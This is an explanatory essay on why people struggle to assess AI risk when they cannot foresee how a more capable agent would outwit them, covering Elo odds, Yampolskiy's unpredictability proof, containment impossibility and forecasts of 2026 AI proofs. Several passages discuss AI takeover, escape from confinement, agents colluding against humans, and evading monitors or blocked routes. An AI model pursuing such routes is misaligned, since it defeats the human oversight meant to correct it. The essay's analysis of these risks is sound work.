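# Why it is hard to assess AI risk when people cannot predict how a more capable agent would outwit them

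## The argument and the terms it needs

One line of argument about the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the fact that people who face a much better opponent can often tell that they will lose but not how, as when a beginner plays a chess champion. The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes a player who has a plan for each of the champion's likely replies and will still almost certainly lose. If the player could predict the move that will decide the game, they would guard against it.

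The same might one day be true of people and an AI that plans better than they do. A cautious conclusion is that nobody should feel safe just because they have an answer to every danger they have thought of, and a more alarming one is that people will probably lose. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, but many disputes about AI risk come from treating support for one as support for the other.

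### Capability gaps, goals and routes

A capability gap is how much better one agent is than another at choosing actions that achieve its goals in a given domain. An agent can be a person, a company or a program, and the size of the gap depends as much on the domain as on the agents. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not tip the board over.

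In chess the gap has a number. Rated players carry an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the difference between two ratings gives the score to expect when the players meet, with a win worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. If the stronger player is D points ahead, then for that player

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equally rated players (D = 0) each have an expected score of 0.5 points a game. At D = 400 the power of ten is 1/10, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At D = 800 it is 1/100, and the expected score is about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The formula uses only the two ratings, which come from past results, and needs no information about how either player plays.

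No comparable scale exists for acting in the world at large. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, and pointed out that this wouldn't tell us what the AI could do, since it might only be very good at IQ tests. Discussions of large gaps therefore use the word "superintelligence" for an AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, reserves the word for an AI that outperforms everyone on every cognitive problem. A large gap in the few domains that bear on power would be enough for the argument. Bostrom listed six: improving AI itself, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work.

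A chess engine has the goal of winning in the sense that it defends its pieces, sets traps and tends to win. Saying that an AI has goals means the same kind of thing and implies nothing about feelings. An AI's goals are misaligned when pursuing them competently leads to outcomes that people do not want. A route is a sequence of actions by which an AI could overpower people or escape their correction, such as being shut down or retrained.

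### What an opponent does to a list of dangers

Engineers who assess the risk of a reactor or a dam start from a list. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed the form that the American nuclear regulator still uses, as the NRC's *Probabilistic risk analysis* confirms. The assessors ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. In the notation of the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the answer is a set of triplets,

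R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}_c,

in which each S is a scenario, L its likelihood and X its consequence. The small c stands for "complete": the set ought to hold every scenario, or at least every important one.

For example, suppose a dam has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of failing because a flood overtops it, 1 in 2,000 of failing through seepage and 1 in 5,000 of failing at the gates. Because these chances are so small, the assessors can add them to estimate the total risk, which comes to 0.0017, or about 1 in 590. If the owners then raise the wall and cut the chance of failure by flood to 1 in 10,000, the total falls to 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. The improvement is real because raising the wall does not make the other kinds of failure more likely. Engineers have probably overlooked some causes of failure, but the record of other dams gives them some idea of how often dams fail from causes that nobody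 listed.

A saboteur who finds the wall too high will go for the gates, so the likelihoods on the list now depend on one another. Each repair pushes the saboteur towards whatever the owners have left open. Arbital calls this pattern in AI the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a capable planner that is blocked from one means to a goal settles on the closest one that remains. If the saboteur also knows things that the assessors do not, some of the open ways in are missing from the list and count as zero in the sum, which makes the total a lower limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it.

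Insurers and generals can assess intelligent opponents because burglars and armies have track records. An AI more capable than any before it would have no track record at its own level of capability.

### The argument in steps

1. An AI may become much better than people at choosing actions that achieve its goals.
2. People could not then list all the routes open to it.
3. So a claim of safety that rests on having closed the listed routes is weak.
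4. The AI may have goals that overpowering people would serve.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof of a claim close to step 2. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that forecasts can still do better than chance. It also does not establish step 2, because people can list an agent's options without predicting which one it will choose. A guard who cannot predict which of a building's six doors a burglar will try can still lock all six. Step 2 needs the further premise that a superintelligence has more options than people can find.

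Step 3 is the modest conclusion that people cannot be confident they are safe merely because they have blocked or ruled out every route they can think of. They may have other grounds for confidence, such as strong evidence that the AI's goals give it no reason to take any route, or a known rule that excludes the outcome whatever the AI tries. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful player can check every line of play, and no opponent, however clever, will beat them.

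The strong conclusion is that a much more capable AI would probably cause a catastrophe. It requires a version of step 4 in which such goals are likely, not just possible, and a separate claim that an AI with those goals would succeed. Not knowing what routes the AI might take doesn't establish either claim. The beginner expects to lose partly because they already know that the champion is trying to win.

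### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a type of checkers program that adjusted how it evaluated positions based on earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. The same programs were clumsy at finishing off a won game, so they surprised their makers without being better at everything.

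Wiener worried mostly about timing. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he thought they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He also made a version of step 4. If a machine learned strategy from war games whose rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

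Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the problem by failing to write a story. In 1962, as he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he wrote about a chimpanzee with an artificially amplified mind. He meant to follow it with the important story, which would have a human hero, but never wrote it. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces his account of trying something similar and receiving a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be able to think of what a much smarter character would do in order to write it down. Later writers, including Yampolskiy, date Vinge's remark to 2001, the year of the collected edition, but Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, already quotes part of it from a 1987 book.

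In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also argued that nobody could safely confine such an intelligence. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, with only a narrow channel to the outside. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. The thought experiment is persuasive about speed, but Vinge assumes that the masters act on the advice.

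People have disagreed ever since about how opaque the wall is. Yampolskiy quotes replies to Vinge from Bostrom and from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who both held that much would stay predictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. The term "Vingean uncertainty" also allows for some prediction, since it means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure of their result. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous has to accept at least this much predictability, because people who could know nothing at all about it could not know that it would be dangerous.

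In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells a story of an AI takeover but warns readers not to focus on the details. He reasoned that a plan a human can invent sets only a lower limit on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could achieve its goals. He treated capability and motive in separate chapters because a being might have great powers and choose not to use them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combine the two and assert the strong conclusion outright. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". They think it is hard to call which strategy a superintelligence would use but easy to call that it would defeat humanity, much as anyone can predict the result of a game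 against a top chess engine. For step 4, they rely on how developers train AI. Training rewards outward behaviour and shapes inner drives only indirectly, just as evolution rewarded ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no energy. An AI with similarly stray drives could harm people without hating them, as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land.

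### The distance between the two conclusions

Critics contest the steps that lead from the modest conclusion to the strong one. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. On goals, Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, look at the results and set clever tests. He also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, since cheap AI monitors could watch a stronger system for signs of malice and billions of other capable AI agents might stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents could collude with one another and leave people out. Both sides are guessing about systems that do not exist, and someone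 who could not list any routes to an AI victory would be no better placed to settle the dispute.

Someone can fully accept the modest conclusion, be certain that superintelligence will come, and still not think catastrophe is probable. Suppose this person sees a 1 in 5 chance that the superintelligence has goals it could advance by overpowering people, and a 1 in 2 chance that it then succeeds. The chance of catastrophe along this path is 1 in 10, which is dreadful but far from "probably". Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Multiplying probabilities gives 99.5 percent only if each of them is at least that high, and being unable to foresee the AI's route does not by itself make any of them that high. It does not justify a low figure either. Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably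 too much.

As for step 1, no AI in late 2026 is much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. But programs are already superhuman in narrow domains such as chess and Go, as Yampolskiy notes. In September 2025, AI Frontiers described systems that drafted legal briefs, solved advanced mathematics problems and diagnosed illnesses at expert level.

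## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky set out the idea behind Vingean uncertainty in two short essays in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says he doesn't know what moves the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov would make in a game, and asks what it then means to believe that Kasparov plays brilliantly. He imagines Kasparov facing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves. He could predict either man's next move only by looking for the best move he could find, so he would give the same answer for both.

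He can still check his belief, because it implies that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against it. The more confident he is that Kasparov is the better player, the more probability he puts on those positions as a group, without having to favour any one of them.

The essay compares this to getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the driver's turns but can predict where the car will end up, and would be just as confident if the drive started in another district and took different roads. The passenger does need to know that the driver wants them to catch the flight, and that the driver can plan and knows the city well enough to get them there.

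### Uncertain moves and a nearly certain result

Information theory provides a way to compare the two kinds of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose a weak player facing Kasparov sees 30 moves that he might make and thinks them equally likely. The uncertainty about his next move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the same player is 99 percent sure of losing, the uncertainty about whether they will lose is

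−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The player is about 60 times as uncertain about one move as about the result of the whole game. This is possible because many sequences of moves lead to the same result.

In a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's companion essay, a weak chess player writes down a probability for each move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. On any single turn, the player assigns the same probabilities to the computer's moves as to Kasparov's. But the player expects to lose to Kasparov and has a much better chance against the computer, which will sometimes pick a terrible move that the player had thought unlikely but possible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness".

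A simpler game shows where the difference comes from. A traveller has to get past ten forks in a road. At each fork one path is safe and the other is fatal, and an onlooker cannot tell which is which. Whether the traveller is an expert who can tell or someone tossing a coin, the onlooker gives each path a 50 percent chance of being chosen. But the expert always gets through, while the coin-tosser gets through on average once in 1,024 attempts. The expert's choices depend on which path is safe, so an onlooker who knew that could predict every turn the expert took.

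Unpredictable moves don't by themselves show that a player is strong. Someone who plays random chess moves is very hard to predict, but any competent player expects to beat them.

### When a surprising move is evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a match against the chess engine Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine everything that can follow from a position, but nobody can work out all of it, and a stronger player knows more of it than a weaker one. So when Stockfish makes a move that looks bad to a human opponent, the human has learned something about the position and should usually become more pessimistic about their chances.

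For example, suppose a spectator sees that Stockfish could sacrifice its queen and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the sacrifice wins. The spectator also thinks that Stockfish would play it half the time if it won, and 1 percent of the time if it didn't. Stockfish plays it. The probability that it wins is now

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

An opponent who picks at random from 30 moves would make the same sacrifice 1 time in 30 whether or not the sacrifice wins, so seeing it would leave the spectator's probability that it wins at 5 percent.

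The jump from 5 to 72 percent comes entirely from the spectator's earlier belief that Stockfish rarely plays bad moves, which thousands of past games support. Without such a record, an observer who sees an AI do something baffling cannot tell whether it was brilliant or a mistake.

### How well weaker players predict stronger ones

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. If you knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move in every position, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. The principle concerns exact prediction, but chess also provides good evidence of how well people and programs can do with predictions that are only sometimes right.

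In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a family of neural networks called Maia to predict the move a human will play instead of the move most likely to win. They made nine models, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900 on the chess site Lichess, and trained each on 12 million games. They tested the models on about 500,000 positions per band, leaving out the opening moves that many players memorise and moves made in a rush. Each model did best on players close to its own band, where it correctly predicted between 50 and 53 percent of moves, and its accuracy fell smoothly for stronger or weaker players.

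In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested the model of 1100-rated players on much stronger players. They also tested the paper's own model, also called Maia-2, which is a single model that takes both players' ratings into account.

| Rating of the players | Moves predicted by the model of 1100-rated players | Moves predicted by Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 54.2% |
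| Over 2000 | 45.9% | 53.9% |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 would average about 0.006 points a game against one rated 2000, losing almost every time. Yet the model of 1100-rated players still predicted nearly half the moves of players above 2000, a drop in accuracy of less than six percentage points. Strong players are also not especially hard to predict for a model trained on many of their games, since Maia-2 did slightly better on them than on the weakest group.

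One reason is that many positions have an obvious best move, such as recapturing a piece, and players of every level find it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's models all became more accurate as the gap in quality between the best move and the second best grew. When Tang and colleagues changed the rating they gave Maia-2 for the player to move, its prediction changed in at most 22 percent of positions. Weak and strong players seem to differ in a minority of their moves.

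Some of the moves that the models miss have nothing to do with skill. Tang and colleagues point out that the same person will not always play the same move in the same position, so no model could get close to 100 percent. Progress has been slow. Maia-3, a successor to the original Maia models, was presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), and *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. It predicts 57.1 percent of moves on a test where the original models predict 51.6 percent.

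The most relevant comparisons for AI are with programs that play far better than people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often pairs of programs chose the same move. Their model of 1100-rated players chose the same move as Leela, a neural-network engine, 57 percent of the time and the same move as Stockfish 42 percent of the time, using the strongest version of each engine that they tested. Leela and Stockfish chose the same move only 47 percent of the time. So a model of weak human players predicted Leela's moves better than Stockfish did, although Stockfish plays far better than those humans.

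These figures probably overstate how well weak players can predict a stronger player's moves. The positions came from human games, so neither engine had been able to steer play into positions that people find confusing. Maia's network design also comes from Leela. And a model that picks the most popular choice among thousands of 1100-rated players probably predicts better than any one of them. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. How similarly two players approach a position also affects how much one surprises the other.

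Predicting half of an opponent's moves is much easier than predicting a plan. If a forecaster has a 57 percent chance of getting each move right, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row is 0.57⁴⁰, or about 1 in 6 billion. At 95 percent a move, it would be about 1 in 8. Forecasting a whole game is harder still, because the forecaster would have to guess every position along the way, while Maia is given the actual position before each prediction.

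### Yampolskiy's proof, line by line

Yampolskiy's short proof by contradiction is a more formal relative of Vinge's principle. Its steps are:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so line 1 must be false.

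The proof needs line 1 to cover every decision, because someone who foresaw only most of them could not copy them all. It therefore shows only that the person would get at least one decision wrong, which is compatible with a forecaster who is right 99 times in 100. The wrong prediction could be about the move that decides the game. In chess it often would be, but that is a fact about chess that Yampolskiy does not derive.

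Line 1 also does not cover probabilities or bounds. A beginner can be 95 percent sure that a grandmaster will recapture when their queen is taken, and be right in about 95 percent of such cases. A beginner can also be completely sure that a bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark one. This follows from how bishops move, so predicting it requires no insight into the opponent.

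The principle is about unaided minds working at normal speed, and the step from line 1 to line 2 assumes that their prediction arrives in time. A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that someone could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Running a second copy of the program on another computer would be faster. Arbital allows for this by adding that the programmers of a superhuman chess engine give up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

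A beginner with a second copy of Deep Blue could make all the same decisions and win many games, but would still be a weak player without it. So line 3 follows from line 2 only if the person makes the predictions unaided. Even an unaided person may match a decision without the ability behind it, for example by guessing one of a chess engine's moves with no idea how to follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes how weaker players fail when they work alongside near-optimal chess programs, because the players can't follow the programs' style of play and the programs don't adjust to theirs. The researchers trained special versions whose positions a much weaker player could take over at any moment and still play well.

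If a person could match the superintelligence unaided in every situation, including new ones, it would be odd to call them less capable. Line 3 is therefore reasonable when prediction is complete, but it fails when prediction is only partial.

Line 4 treats being smart as a position on a single scale. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that versions of Stockfish that searched more deeply were much stronger but predicted human moves about equally well, and concluded that Stockfish improves in a largely different direction from people. A character in "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect", a short story quoted in apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), describes a difference in Elo rating as a summary of many small differences in skill. Most of these differences favour the same player, and how much each one matters depends on which positions tend to come up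 when the two players meet. A large gap is still real, and Kasparov would beat a club player even if the club player understood one type of endgame better. But because skill is made up of many parts, the proof has to be applied to one domain at a time, and it fails in domains where people already play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although he thinks that safer AI is worth working towards. His proof doesn't establish that impossibility. People can't predict where a grandmaster's light-squared bishop will be in ten moves, but they can be sure it won't be on a dark square. An AI could be unpredictable in the same way and still never do anything harmful. Whether people could know that a real AI would never do harm depends on what they can find out about its goals and options.

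### A limit that has nothing to do with intelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) presents another impossibility result that often appears beside Yampolskiy's. It uses the theory of computation to argue that no procedure can reliably identify harmful programs. The journal version of January 2021 attracted a lot of press coverage. The proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

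Suppose, the argument goes, that a procedure called Harm could always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so Harm cannot exist.

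The harmful program in this proof could be simple, such as a few lines of code attached to a dangerous machine. The result would be the same if the examiner were a superintelligence and the program's author a child. Yampolskiy's argument depends on a capability gap, so it would not apply to a predictor as smart as the AI. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues holds however intelligent the predictor is, because it is about procedures that have to work on every possible program.

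That generality also limits the theorem's practical importance. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that a parallel proof shows there is no general procedure for deciding whether a program will behave like a calculator. Engineers still make reliable calculators because they only have to judge the program they are building, and they can design it to be easy to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, similarly holds that the theorem does not rule out practical work on safety.

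Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that methods for proving programs correct work only on narrow classes of program, such as software for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the theorem some weight. They point out that language models can in principle carry out any computation, and they think developers must show that a system's harmful behaviour could not depend on arbitrary computations. These are reasons to expect checking an advanced AI to be difficult, but the theorem does not show that it would be impossible.

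Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer their own argument, which does depend on intelligence. They say that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. If there were a simple method for predicting whether a highly intelligent AI would behave safely, the AI could apply it to itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such method exists. They admit that they have no proof of the first premise and rely on its intuitive plausibility.

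The premise is plausible for exact decisions but much less so for broad categories of decisions. A person choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will have until they have thought about it, but they already know they will not eat the plate. Predicting that a system will be safe means predicting a broad category of behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define safety as the system's behaviour leading to some outcome within a set of acceptable ones, and accept that people can be sure of this without predicting every output.

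### What predicting the result requires

The passenger on the way to the airport knew what the driver wanted and had reason to think the driver could do it. Similarly, to predict who will win a contest without predicting the moves, someone must know what each side is trying to achieve and have earlier evidence that one side is better at achieving it in that domain. The Go match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo in March 2016 shows what can happen when someone knows the goals but lacks that evidence.

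Lee was among the best Go players in the world. Before his match against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, he forecast that he would win all five games, or perhaps four. He lost four games to one. He knew AlphaGo's goal, but he had judged its strength from the games it had won the previous October against Fan Hui, the European champion and a much weaker player than Lee. DeepMind had spent the months in between improving the program.

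In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that some professional commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, or about 13 bits of surprise. AlphaGo won the game. Someone who shared Lee's forecast had good reason to think at first that the move was a blunder, while someone who already knew how strong the program was had good reason to think the same move meant Lee was in trouble.

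Lee won the fourth game with a move that the network had rated just as improbable for a human. So the better player can also fail to predict the weaker player's moves. Under the Elo formula, a score of 4–1 corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, although five games are far too few to measure it well. With a gap of that size, the weaker player can expect to win occasionally.

Both kinds of evidence are much thinner for a conflict between AI and humanity than for a board game. The rules of chess define what counts as winning, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion by which it chose its moves. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals this way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its makers might think that it has learned to solve mazes, but when they let it out with a tin of red paint, it paints the floor, because it has learned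 to like red ground. They conclude that people cannot first establish an AI's goals and then use them to predict its behaviour, because finding out the goals already requires predicting what the AI would do in new situations.

This is equally a problem for anyone who says that an AI will be safe because it has good goals and for anyone who is sure that it will try to overpower people. Those who expect such an attempt reply that they do not need to know the exact goal. In a passage from Arbital that Yampolskiy quotes, explorers find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can tell that something very intelligent designed it to move energy around efficiently, even though they do not know what the energy was for. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any large goal, so an AI might try to get them whatever it ultimately wanted. This is a good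 reason to expect some kinds of behaviour from an AI that pursues a large goal without much restraint, but people would still have to find out whether a given AI is like that.

The evidence that an AI would be superior is also indirect. Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Stockfish to AIs that steer the real world, and say that the smarter these are, the easier it is to predict that they will get wherever they are going. If "smarter" means better at getting what it wants in the world against everyone who opposes it, this is true almost by definition, and the difficult part is showing that a particular AI would be smarter in that sense. Stockfish's rating comes from a large number of games that began with equal forces. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI against humanity, and those two would not begin with equal forces. Superhuman skill at chess or Go is weaker evidence about a contest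 in which nobody knows what positions would come up or which skills would matter most.

Someone who is 99 percent sure that humanity would lose to a certain AI is claiming that the AI has an advantage as decisive as an 800-point rating gap in chess, in a domain that has no ratings. The comparison with Stockfish does not apply to a person who thinks the chances are even, because that person is as uncertain as possible about who would win. To move from even odds in either direction, people would need evidence from smaller contests in areas such as hacking, persuasion and strategy, and some idea of how much success in each would count towards winning the larger one.

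## How many options the real world offers a capable planner

People's ability to list everything an opponent might do depends on the domain as well as the opponent. A superintelligence that could only play noughts and crosses would gain nothing from being clever. The argument about AI therefore depends on the domains that bear on power, such as politics, biology and computer networks, offering far more options than noughts and crosses does.

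A domain is rich for a given outcome if it has too many options for people to search and no known rule excludes that outcome. The same domain can therefore be rich for one outcome and not for another. In chess, for example, people cannot search all the ways to win, but they know the rules prevent a light-squared bishop from ever reaching a dark square.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can neither hold all its options there in mind nor sharply bound them. It is strongly uncontainable when people also would not recognise the winning option even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky attributes this to the agent knowing some fact that people don't, without which its plan makes no sense.

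The difference matters to anyone who hopes to make an AI submit its plans for approval. Reviewers who could never have thought of a dangerous plan may still see the danger when they read it. If uncontainability is strong, they would see no reason to think the plan would work, even after reading it.

### From noughts and crosses to air conditioning

Players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 different orders. A computer can check them all almost instantly, and a person can learn the few patterns needed to avoid losing to any opponent, however capable.

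Chess is different because, with about 30 legal moves a turn and 40 turns for each side, there are roughly 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, possible games. A strong engine is therefore cognitively uncontainable for a human opponent. It may even look strongly uncontainable, since the opponent can see a winning queen sacrifice and mistake it for a blunder. But the opponent knows all the rules and lacks only the time to work out their consequences. If the engine also showed its answer to each reply, the opponent could check the sacrifice, provided there were few enough replies to follow. When there are millions, the opponent doesn't have time to check them, so the distinction between uncontainable and strongly uncontainable makes little practical difference.

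Now suppose a player cares only about the recorded result and can do more than make legal moves. They could annoy their opponent, bribe them to lose, pay off the referee or swap two pieces while nobody is looking. Tournament organisers have thought of many such tricks and have rules against them, so people are not helpless in a rich domain. But the organisers can't know they have thought of everything, because nobody has a complete theory of what distracts or tempts a person. Most of these tricks show only ordinary uncontainability, because anyone who read a plan to bribe the referee, for example, would see how it was meant to work. A trick that relied on an undiscovered quirk of human psychology could show strong uncontainability.

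Even noughts and crosses is safe only while the program can do nothing but choose a square. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. A novice who knows that a chess engine won't tip the board over relies on a similar restriction. People can make an AI easier to contain by limiting what it can do, but they have to be sure that the limits hold. An AI that is allowed to talk to people already has a wide range of options.

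Yudkowsky's example of strong uncontainability is an air conditioner. An 11th-century builder who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water over parts of it. If a visitor from the future showed the builder a sketch of an air conditioner, the builder would have no reason to expect it to cool anything. To see why it works, the builder would need to know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, and that electricity can drive a compressor.

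The builder was probably as intelligent as the engineers who later invented air conditioning, but the engineers could draw on several more centuries of experiments. Strong uncontainability can therefore arise without a difference in intelligence, which makes it easier to believe that people today are vulnerable to it in some domains. This also suggests that an AI would not get this advantage just by thinking faster. It would have to learn something people do not know, or draw a conclusion they have missed from their existing results.

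The builder could also switch the machine on and feel the cold air. This is a much easier way to tell whether the design works than studying a drawing, and a failed trial of a cooling device does little harm. Nobody could safely test a suspected plan to overpower humanity this way.

### Surprise without superiority

An agent can be unpredictable because it tries options that people do not consider, even if it is worse than they are at finding what works. Engineers once tried to produce a clock circuit with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps those that raise its score. The algorithm arranged the transistors into a radio that picked up a regular signal from outside the circuit. Few engineers would have thought of this, but the algorithm had no built-in knowledge of radios and could not have designed one on request.

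Suppose a part has 1,000 possible designs, of which 20 work. Engineers examine 200 familiar designs and find 10 that work. A program tests 50 designs at random and finds, on average, only one that works. Still, any working design it finds has an even chance of being one the engineers never considered.

Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. If so, they are poor evidence of a capability gap, but they still support the modest conclusion that a list of dangers can be incomplete, even when the opponent is less capable than the people who wrote it.

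### What people foresaw of the AI proofs of 2026

Recent mathematics offers a better test, because AI systems have found things that the best mathematicians looked for and missed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts the events. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

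Some people had foreseen the general trend, but almost everyone misjudged the timing. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to solve thousands of conjectures within a few years, including a few famous ones. Yet about five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, he suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035, although many of its users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

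The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. A beginner facing a chess champion can at least predict the result, but the forecasters of 2026 often could not. They lacked good evidence of how strong the newest systems were, as Lee Sedol did before his match with AlphaGo.

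OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof used many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients". Many researchers had assumed that any proof would need new theories. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

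In Keating's description of the quasi-Riemann proof, the pieces were within reach but there were too many ways to put them together, which fits ordinary uncontainability well. Alpöge describes something similar in his account of the Riemann proof. He had steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood, and Claude then went well beyond him. One step needed a long chain of mathematical transformations, and for a sum of length X Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He had not found the step himself, but he could see that it was right once he saw it.

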